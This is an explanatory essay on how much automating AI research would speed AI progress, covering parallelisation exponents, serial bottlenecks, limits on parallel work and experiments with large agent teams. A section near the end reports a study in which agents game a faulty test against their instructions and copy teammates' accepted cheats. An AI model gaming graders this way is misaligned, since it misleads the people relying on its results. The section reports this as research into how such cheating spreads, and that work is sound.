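# How much AI research automation would speed up AI progress: less than proportional gains, proportional gains or sudden jumps

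## What is being sped up, and what sublinear, linear and sudden mean

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of building and improving AI systems. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI companies now use their own systems for a growing share of it, including writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems did all of the work, one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now.

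Researchers disagree about how much faster AI would then improve. Some expect a modest gain, because research depends on more than the number of people doing it. Others think each advance could speed up the next until years of progress fit into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls this an intelligence explosion. Some of the disagreement arises only because people use the same words for different things.

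### How AI research works

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a program adjusts those numbers, often for months, until the model does well on its training data. Researchers improve models by changing parts of this procedure, such as the design of the network or the mix of data.

A researcher might suspect that a model would learn mathematics faster if it were trained on the easy problems first. She writes the code, sorts the data and trains two small models, one with the new order and one without. Small models take little compute to train, so she can be wrong several times. If the new order works better, she repeats the comparison with larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. The company uses the change in the training run for its next main model only if the advantage holds, and that run can take three months or more.

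OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of work inside the company, describes much the same process. Researchers design improvements, write tests to judge them, build the infrastructure to try them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful improvements into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others.

AI research can also be divided more finely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is named after a US database of occupations. It lists more than sixty tasks in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). The "run" phase, for example, includes monitoring training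 runs for problems, keeping large clusters of machines working and keeping the public service online. Epoch AI rated every task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Automation does not reach all of these tasks at once, and an AI system can be very good at building things but of little use for deciding what to build. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools as they go) into Epoch AI's six phases. Every category had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

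### What goes in and what comes out

AI research has three main inputs: labour, experiment compute and data. Labour is measured here in effective researchers, the number of skilled human researchers equivalent to all the human and AI research labour available. Experiment compute is the computer time used to test ideas. As for data, models have learned mostly from internet text and expert demonstrations, but the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to work that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and coding, models now also learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check.

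Labour and compute used to be separate, but they overlap when the researchers are AI programs, which run on chips. In October 2025 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that around 44% of it went to running finished models and the rest to training and experiments. A company can run more AI researchers on the computing power it uses for finished models, but this doesn't give it any more for training and experiments.

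On the output side, progress comes partly from more and better chips and partly from better software, meaning algorithms, data and code. Software matters most for the question of speed, because a company can put a software improvement to use almost immediately, while new chips depend on factories that take years to build. Researchers measure software progress in several ways:

- Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that it doubles every 4.5 months or so through software alone.
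- Inference efficiency is how little compute it takes to run a model of a given ability. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the doubling time of both kinds of efficiency at roughly six months, with substantial uncertainty.
- Capability indices combine a model's scores on many tests into one number.

AI can improve by different amounts on these measures. Forethought, a research organisation, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its successor GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper and faster system of similar ability, whereas GPT-4 was more capable. A developer can often choose which kind to make, because more efficient training also allows a bigger and better model for the same compute. But nobody has a good way to weigh halving the price of an existing ability against adding a new one. Chan and colleagues, who need a single number for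 software quality in their model, call the lack of one frustrating and set the issue aside. Any claim that AI progress has doubled in pace therefore depends on the choice of measure.

Counts of activity are even weaker evidence. OpenAI's follow-up report of November 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, lists lines of code changed and research experiments among its outputs, alongside a capability index. Both counts can rise steeply while models improve no faster than before, and OpenAI had warned in September that the overall pace would probably not rise as fast as such figures.

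The pace of progress is how much AI systems improve per unit of calendar time, not how good they are. A speed-up is the pace divided by what it would have been without AI doing research, so with a 2x speed-up, one year brings the progress that would otherwise have taken two. Nobody can observe the pace without AI doing research, so the speed-up is easy to get wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to news reports, including Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A comparison with the previous year can also include the effects of new chips and new staff, so it need not equal the speed-up from AI.

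### Where the "millions of AI researchers" come from

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To get the figure, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens that one developer could generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one day of a researcher's work.

For the top of the fraction they take OpenAI, which has enough compute for running models to produce on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day, or ten trillion. For the bottom they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average, half a million, in runs of up to eight hours. Hence:

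10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million. The number of tokens in a researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

They follow a method that Epoch AI had used a year earlier, and the older calculation shows how uncertain the bottom number is. Epoch AI converted tokens to workers in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, so an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens and OpenAI's output at the time would have matched 80 million workers. The second counts the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour, which puts a working day at 800,000 to 8 million tokens and the workforce at 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.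 Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000.

None of these figures is a count of researchers at work today. Epoch AI said explicitly that its digital workers could do only the tasks AI already handled. Chan and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems have reached expert level, and they assume that those systems will cost about as much to run as today's. That assumption matters a lot because, as Forethought points out, the first systems to match human experts might do it by brute force, thinking for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. Costs have been falling fast, so this might not last long, but it would make the workforce's arrival more gradual than the division suggests. Reaching 20 million would also take all the compute that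 OpenAI has for running models, including what now serves its customers.

Still, even the low estimate is far above the number of researchers today. Chan and colleagues put the number at frontier companies in the thousands. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000, including sales and product staff. Compared with 8,000 people, the low estimate of 2 million AI researchers would be a 250-fold increase, and 20 million would be a 2,500-fold one. "A thousand times as many researchers" is a reasonable round figure for what full automation, the point at which AI systems do every task in AI research without human labour, might bring. Actual use is far lower. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour, and an hour of an agent's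 time is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's.

### More researchers now, and better AI later

Suppose a company got a thousand times as many researchers overnight, with the same chips and the same state of knowledge. If the pace of AI progress rose a thousandfold, the response would be linear, meaning the gain is proportional to the number of researchers. If it rose by less, the response would be sublinear.

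In a common model, multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the pace of progress by N to the power λ (lambda), the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, the response is linear. With a thousand times as many researchers, the pace is about 32 times as high if λ is 0.5, and less than 6 times as high if λ is 0.25.

People who take an intelligence explosion seriously do not generally assume a linear response. Forethought roughly estimates that orders of magnitude more research labour might cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to "a month or two", a three- to sixfold speed-up. If the workforce had grown a thousandfold, λ would be roughly 0.16 to 0.26, which is very sublinear.

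On the other side, Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This is a good reason to think labour matters at present staffing levels. It is weaker evidence about what would happen at a thousand times those levels, because the most useful work tends to get done first, and because having fewer researchers is not the same as having slower ones.

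A different question is how the pace changes over the following months and years, once the AI researchers start producing better AI. Better AI makes the researchers more effective on the same chips, so they can produce still better AI. But each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Forethought illustrates the contest with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, so progress is slowing. If it takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, so progress is speeding up.

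In Forethought's version, two researchers always write twice as much as one, which is a linear response. In the last two rows of the table, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 50%.

| Output when researchers double | Papers needed for each further doubling of efficiency | Months for the first three doublings | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 (linear) | ×3 | 2, 3, 4.5 | slows down |
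| ×2 (linear) | ×1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | speeds up |
| ×1.5 (sublinear) | ×2 | 2, 2.7, 3.6 | slows down |
| ×1.5 (sublinear) | ×1.25 | 2, 1.7, 1.4 | speeds up |

People tend to overlook the case in the bottom row. Each doubling of the workforce loses a quarter of its potential output to crowding, yet each doubling of efficiency still comes sooner than the last, because difficulty grows more slowly than output. In the top row, extra researchers lose nothing to crowding, but progress still fades. So evidence that a thousand researchers achieve much less than a thousand times what one does is not by itself evidence against an intelligence explosion. Crowding does make the condition for an explosion harder to meet. Economists express that condition as a single ratio, the returns to research effort.

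### Jumps

A jump is a gain that arrives much faster than the preceding trend implied. It might come from a new method or from crossing a threshold, such as when AI systems take over the last task that still had to wait for a human.

Progress can reinforce itself without jumps. Forethought says its own analysis does not need them and relies on "business as usual" improvements feeding back into AI research. In the accelerating rows of the table, every step is a doubling, and only the intervals shrink. Someone who checks once a year might not be able to tell this kind of acceleration from a jump, but the two call for different evidence. A feedback loop should show up as a bend in the trend, while a jump may come with no warning in the trend.

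Forethought cites an analysis of post-training enhancements, which are changes made after a model's main training, such as better prompting or added tools. In particular domains, single innovations often improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a roughly hundredfold increase. If efficiency normally doubles every six months, a fivefold gain equals about fourteen months of ordinary progress, and a hundredfold gain equals more than three years. Most of these gains were narrow, though, and the smooth overall trend is partly made up of such gains. A new method produces a jump in the pace of AI progress only if it improves much of what AI systems do.

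### What holds back a larger workforce

Four limits could keep a thousandfold increase in researchers from speeding up progress anywhere near a thousandfold. Researchers working at once on the same few promising ideas will often find the same things, which wastes some of the extra labour. Some steps cannot begin until others have finished, and Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that progress may hit a cap set by our ability to divide, coordinate and recombine the work of millions of virtual researchers. Experiments need chips, and adding AI researchers does not produce more of them. And as long as AI systems cannot do certain tasks, people have to do them at human speed.

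## Why many researchers repeat each other's work

If the owner of a factory that makes 1,000 chairs a day builds an identical one next door, the two factories can make 2,000 chairs a day, and the second thousand are as useful as the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the number of researchers doesn't necessarily double useful output in this way. Two identical teams working on the same question may both find the same algorithm, and the second copy is worth almost nothing because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

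Better coordination removes only part of the loss. If fifty researchers all want to make training cheaper and a manager gives each of them a different idea, nobody repeats anybody's work, but one researcher gets the fiftieth-best idea, which will probably help less than the best one.

### A thousand times as many researchers

Economists call this crowding the "stepping on toes" effect. The parallelisation exponent λ, which measures it, goes back to a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply a version of that model to AI researchers:

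growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of effective researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The last term represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. At any moment A is fixed, so each doubling of the workforce multiplies the pace by 2^λ. A thousandfold increase in the workforce is about ten doublings.

| λ | Gain in pace from each doubling | Pace with 1,000 times as many researchers | Time for what used to be a year of progress |
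|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 8× | 6½ weeks |
| 0.5 | 41% | 32× | 12 days |
| 0.75 | 68% | 178× | 2 days |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000× | 9 hours |

These figures leave out every other limit, including the supply of chips, so they are not forecasts. But they show that two people who agree on the size of the AI workforce can still disagree more than twentyfold about its effect.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of the workforce raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, which would not hold if the workforce hit the cap that Trammell warns of.

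### Evidence from human research

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so that a hundredfold increase in research effort speeds up research about thirtyfold. They describe this as a conservative estimate of something hard to measure. They took the value from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and also cite work by Charles Jones and John Williams with some evidence for a λ above 0.5. Even if λ is above 0.5, a thousandfold larger workforce could speed up research by anything from 32 to 1,000 times.

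It's hard to do better because the historical record mixes two effects. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers in the world grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The extra researchers may have repeated each other's work, or they may have worked well together but the remaining ideas were harder to find.

A long record of steady growth can't settle how large the speed-up would be. In the model, technology grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and that β is 2.4. If λ is 0.75, technology then grows by 1.25% a year. A λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.96 gives the same rate. This growth record therefore fits both a 178-fold speed-up, with the higher λ, and an 8-fold one, with the lower. Estimates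 from AI's own history have much the same problem.

The human figure of 0.75 might also be too low for AI. As a field grows, it may have to recruit less able people, because the most able tend to join first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that this explains about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" effect. A company can avoid this problem by running more copies of its best model. If that closed half of the gap between 0.75 and 1, λ would be 0.875, and a thousandfold workforce would raise the pace about 420-fold instead of 178-fold.

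Competition also causes duplication, which AI automation might reduce. *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005) starts from a finding in research on patent races that rival firms choose projects more alike than would be best for society. AI agents inside one company need not race each other for patents, although the companies would still compete.

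Some overlap is also worth funding. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model for the US Air Force, which had to decide how many competing projects to fund. The case for running several at once was strongest when the technical advance sought was large and development was still in its early, cheap stages, because nobody knows at that point which approach will work. If each approach independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Another ten attempts raise that chance by 23 percentage points, to 88%.

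### Copies of the same model

That calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. If ten researchers think so alike that they all succeed or all fail together, their combined chance of success is still 10%. Trammell gives the example of quantum mechanics, which Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Copies of a model would tend to share blind spots, even if each were as clever as Einstein.

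There is already some evidence that AI agents repeat each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game together, and 18 of them gave their working copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic told a group of agents to work together while each made something impressive. More than half chose to make either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still hit similar failures.

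The agents in these tests had the same instructions and almost no history of their own. Anthropic expects more variety from agents with different backgrounds, though still less than among people. A company can also create variety by training copies differently or giving them different starting assumptions. Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually become more diverse than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

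A human recruit needs years of education and then time to learn how a laboratory works, but a new copy of an AI system can start with everything an existing copy knows and read the team's code and experiment logs straight away. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together.

Shared logs help most with work that somebody has already finished, and less when two agents are about to have the same idea. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which two agents were improving libexpat, a library for reading a common file format. Both wrote the same feature in nearly identical code, down to the name of a helper function, before either could see the other's attempt. One agent then posted a note to claim its next piece of work, but the other would have had to reread the right note to see the claim. Within 13 minutes the pair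 had built two features twice, and the second versions added nothing to the best score.

Copies of an AI model probably repeat finished work less than people do, but they are more likely to choose the same next step. Which effect is larger depends on how well a person or program assigns the work.

### Experiments with more agents

The direct way to measure λ would be to give the same problem to larger and larger teams and see how fast each makes progress. Trammell proposes doing this with the problem of training a small language model efficiently, and says researchers have barely studied the question. Every team would need to work for the same length of time, because otherwise a slowdown could come either from crowding or from the problem getting harder as the easy gains run out.

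*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares one agent with four agents working in parallel on each of four tasks. Four agents did better on three of the tasks. On one of these, a programming contest puzzle, their average best score was 21% higher than a single agent's. On the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, four agents did no better than one.

Progress also flattened in the second half of the budget, when the four agents improved their score on the contest puzzle by only 1.2% and, on another task, cut the number of processor steps a program needed by only 2.4%. Letting the agents communicate didn't reliably help. On one task, a communicating team led the separate agents by 13% for the same spending, but on the contest puzzle it was slightly behind. Periodically clearing the agents' accumulated history helped on at least one task, which suggests that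 part of the slowdown came from agents getting stuck in their earlier thinking.

These numbers can't be turned into a value of λ. A score that is 21% higher doesn't mean progress was 21% faster, since the last few points on a puzzle can be much harder to get than the first. Results from four agents also may not hold for a thousand. Still, the task most like AI research was the one where extra agents didn't help, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming a high λ.

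How a team divides its work seems to matter as much as whether its members share results. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of agents on writing kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. In all seven comparisons, the kernels from agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently, and in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from agents that shared experience but had no roles. Sharing everything with everyone can waste computation, or lead a whole team to settle on one approach too early.

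Crowding looks milder when there are many separate places to search. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and gave them a shared forum. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. The team found far more flaws per token overall, but about half of them lay outside the areas where the separate agents had to look. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

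The team kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, and only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so there were evidently many left to find. But Anthropic didn't compare 45 agents with 10 or 100, so we can't tell from this test how the rate depends on team size.

### Two enormous proofs

Much larger projects have succeeded in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalise a known argument, which means rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Their proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and runs to 13 million lines of code.

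Several early attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. An agent could look at the tree to see what to prove next.

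Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains in a timeline of the run that the unit of work was one theorem statement. This made the project unusually easy to divide. A precise statement specifies what one agent has to prove, and other agents can build on it before the proof exists. Lean then checks the finished proof, so the agents don't have to trust each other's work.

Dividing the work still took judgement. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent looked into a lemma that another had expected to take days, and found that it depended on a result expected to take months.

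The second project was even larger. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math, an AI company, directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents began with a plan that divides the proof into 108 milestones. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published the plan in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

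Both projects had a known goal and a mostly known way to reach it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalisation can now do. The finite-groups project involved some discovery, because the agents had to get around a flaw in one published argument and proved a new result along the way, but they were repairing an existing plan.

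Anthropic later repeated the Fermat project with many more agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the original team. These agents worked without a researcher's guidance or Prove2Me, using only general tools such as a shared database for claiming tasks and leaving notes.

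We can't estimate λ from this comparison because the teams differed in more than size. The second team used a newer model, and Anthropic gave it 47 lemmas from the first proof and a list of 60 statements that outlined the proof. Its proof was also a seventh as long and took a third as many tokens. The run took about a ninth of the time, so the thousand agents generated tokens only about three times as fast as the original dozens. The average agent must have written much less per hour, perhaps because many were waiting for instructions or for Lean to finish checking.

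### Whether AI research divides as easily

Some AI research, such as writing faster kernels, resembles these proofs. Anyone can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and time how long it takes. Many agents can work on different kernels, and the company can use all their improvements together, so λ could be quite high for this work.

In other research, people have to decide which questions are worth asking because they have no list of statements to prove. An experiment also rarely settles a question as firmly as Lean verifies a proof. Results may not combine well either, whereas a lemma stays true whatever other lemmas the team proves. For example, two changes to a training method might each help alone but help no more together than one does, perhaps because they fix the same weakness.

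Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours without a clear plan. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes, and the drop was steep for the older models. Teams of 80 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided most conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and merged most of their changes. Giving the agents roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games they made were bad. Anthropic blamed the models' poor taste, which extra agents with the same taste can't fix.

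The improvement between model generations means that λ for AI teams may rise as models get better at working together. The tools can also improve. Trammell's example is Anthropic's work on agent teams. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used one such team of sixteen agents to write a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, at a cost of $20,000. But a compiler has a clear test of success, so writing one is closer to the Fermat proof than to choosing a research direction.

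A single λ for AI research is therefore an average over very different kinds of work. The successes in mathematics are good evidence that large teams can complete work that splits into checkable pieces, but much weaker evidence about research where most of the work is figuring out what the pieces are.

### When bad methods spread

Teams avoid repetition by reading each other's work, but they can also pick up each other's bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied one such habit in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and accept the failure.

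Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

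The equivalent in AI research would be a trick that raises a benchmark score without improving the model. If hundreds of agents copy the trick, the company has many results to recheck and has made less progress than it would seem from the scores. Hiding the agents' work from one another would slow the spread of the trick, but the agents would then repeat more of each other's work.

The size of the problem outside the laboratory is uncertain, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The choice of model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

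## Research steps that must be done one after another

A team whose members never repeat each other's work would still spend much of its time waiting, because some experiments can't be designed until others have finished. Suppose a model gets worse at mathematics halfway through its training, and a team wants to know why. The first experiment suggests that one source of data is responsible. The second compares ways of filtering that source, the third refines the best filter, and the fourth tries it on a larger model. If each experiment takes five days, the project takes twenty, whether the team has ten researchers or ten thousand. The serial depth of a project is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

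A team can sometimes shorten a chain by running every follow-up experiment that a result might call for before that result arrives, then ignoring the ones that turn out not to matter. If each experiment could lead to any of ten next experiments, finishing a chain of four experiments in five days takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 experiments. That uses almost 280 times as much compute as running only the four, and it only works if someone can list the possible results in advance.

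Trammell considers the extreme version, in which a company with enough chips skips research and tests every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Just storing them with today's technology would take a structure too big for light to have crossed in the history of the universe.

### Training runs

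A training run also has to proceed in order, because each small adjustment to the model's numbers is calculated from the model as the previous adjustment left it. Many chips can share the arithmetic for one adjustment, but the next adjustment can't start until they have finished. More chips therefore let a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening a single long experiment requires other improvements, such as faster chips.

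Frontier training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that OpenAI already spent 90 to 100 days training GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In July 2025 Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that the trend would reach around 2027.

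The limit exists because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. If a run has to end on a fixed date, starting earlier gives it more computing time but commits the company to older algorithms and chips. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the value of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips, for the same money, by a factor of 1.35. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

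By the same formula, companies would want shorter training runs if AI sped up research. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as they do now, the best length would fall to about a month.

A three-month training run delays when the better model can start helping with research. It doesn't limit a company to four improvements a year, because research continues while the model trains.

### A ceiling on parallel work

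The formula in which N times as many researchers multiply the pace of progress by N^λ leaves out steps that must be done one after another. If λ is 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would speed up progress a millionfold. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), Trammell argues that the formula can't be right, because it means that enough researchers could produce any pace of progress, starting today.

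His example is a robot factory whose owner wants to produce robots more quickly or cheaply. However many engineers join the project, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and it will probably take several rounds before the factory does better. Extra engineers can't remove this wait unless they have a very accurate simulator of the production line, which would let them test many changes at once.

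Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. The term covers anything that helps people or AI systems divide up research, coordinate it and put the results together, including software for running teams of agents. In his model, the research effort that counts is the smaller of two quantities:

effective research effort = min(research inputs available, research inputs that present tools can absorb)

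The second quantity is the ceiling on parallel work. Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers, AI raises the number to 5 million, and only 50,000 can usefully work in parallel. If λ is 0.75, the standard formula gives a 178-fold speed-up. With the ceiling, only the first tenfold increase counts, so the speed-up is 5.6-fold and the other 4.95 million researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

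Those numbers are made up, since nobody knows where the ceiling is for AI research. Historical data don't help much either. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, and a ceiling that nobody has hit is hard to estimate from past data.

The ceiling can also rise, because AI researchers can work on better tools as well as better models. What happens after full automation depends on how fast it rises:

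| How fast the ceiling rises | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the effective research workforce | The standard result holds, including an explosion if the standard model predicts one |
| Faster than the technology advances, but more slowly than the workforce grows | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating |

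Even the last case could be a dramatic change. If AI efficiency went from doubling every six months to doubling every month and then stayed at that rate, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year instead of fourfold, though this would not be an explosion in Trammell's sense.

The usual argument for an explosion relies on evidence that the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research effort going into them. In Trammell's model, such growth is still necessary for an explosion driven by software alone, but it is not sufficient, because the ceiling might rise too slowly. Trammell doesn't claim that it will, only that forecasts have left out a quantity that could change their conclusions.

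Trammell proposes an experiment that could measure both that quantity and λ. Larger and larger teams of agents would work on improving the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Researchers would look for the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then give the agents better coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. The second measurement matters more for choosing between the three cases, which depend on how fast the limit on useful team size rises rather than on its current level.

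Trammell also suggests looking at how people have improved NanoGPT so far. If the improvements work independently, different people could have found them all at the same time. If many of them work only when combined with earlier ones, they probably had to be found in order.

### Ten million times as many researchers

Limits on parallel work can take effect gradually. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a case, which they credit to Trammell, where a growing population of researchers takes on the most easily divided tasks first. Each new group then has less it can usefully do in parallel, until almost everyone is waiting for experiments that have to happen in order.

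To represent this, they replace the power law with a logarithm:

growth rate of technology = θ × ln(S)

S is again the number of effective researchers, and θ is a constant. They choose the units of S so that, at today's numbers, a 1% increase in researchers raises the growth rate by 0.75%, as in their main model. This makes ln(S) equal to 4/3 today. Multiplying the number of researchers by ten million adds ln(10⁷), or about 16.1, bringing ln(S) to 17.5. The growth rate is therefore 13 times as high, rising from a base rate of 1.5% a year to 19.6%.

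The two formulas agree about small changes today but differ enormously about large ones:

| Increase in researchers | Speed-up with the power law (λ = 0.75) | Speed-up with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 1,000× | 178× | 6.2× |
| 10,000,000× | about 178,000× | 13× |

With the logarithm, each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount to the growth rate, so it raises the rate by a smaller percentage than the doubling before. The speed-up has no strict ceiling, but it is limited in practice, because a hundredfold speed-up would take about 10⁵⁷ times as many researchers.

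The 19.6% is optimistic in one way, because the calculation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find as technology advances. The base rate also covers technology across the whole economy, including drug trials and power stations as well as software. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the calculation to test their own claim that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" under these assumptions, especially if ideas do get harder to find.

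No particular evidence supports the logarithm, though. Its main use is to show how little we learn about a thousandfold increase from data on small increases, because both formulas fit the same starting point.

### Whether insight can only come in sequence

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that routine parts of AI research, such as tuning settings and speeding up code, can be split among many agents, but that new architectures and training methods depend on insight. Liang calls insight "fundamentally serial", meaning that extra copies of an AI system won't produce it any sooner.

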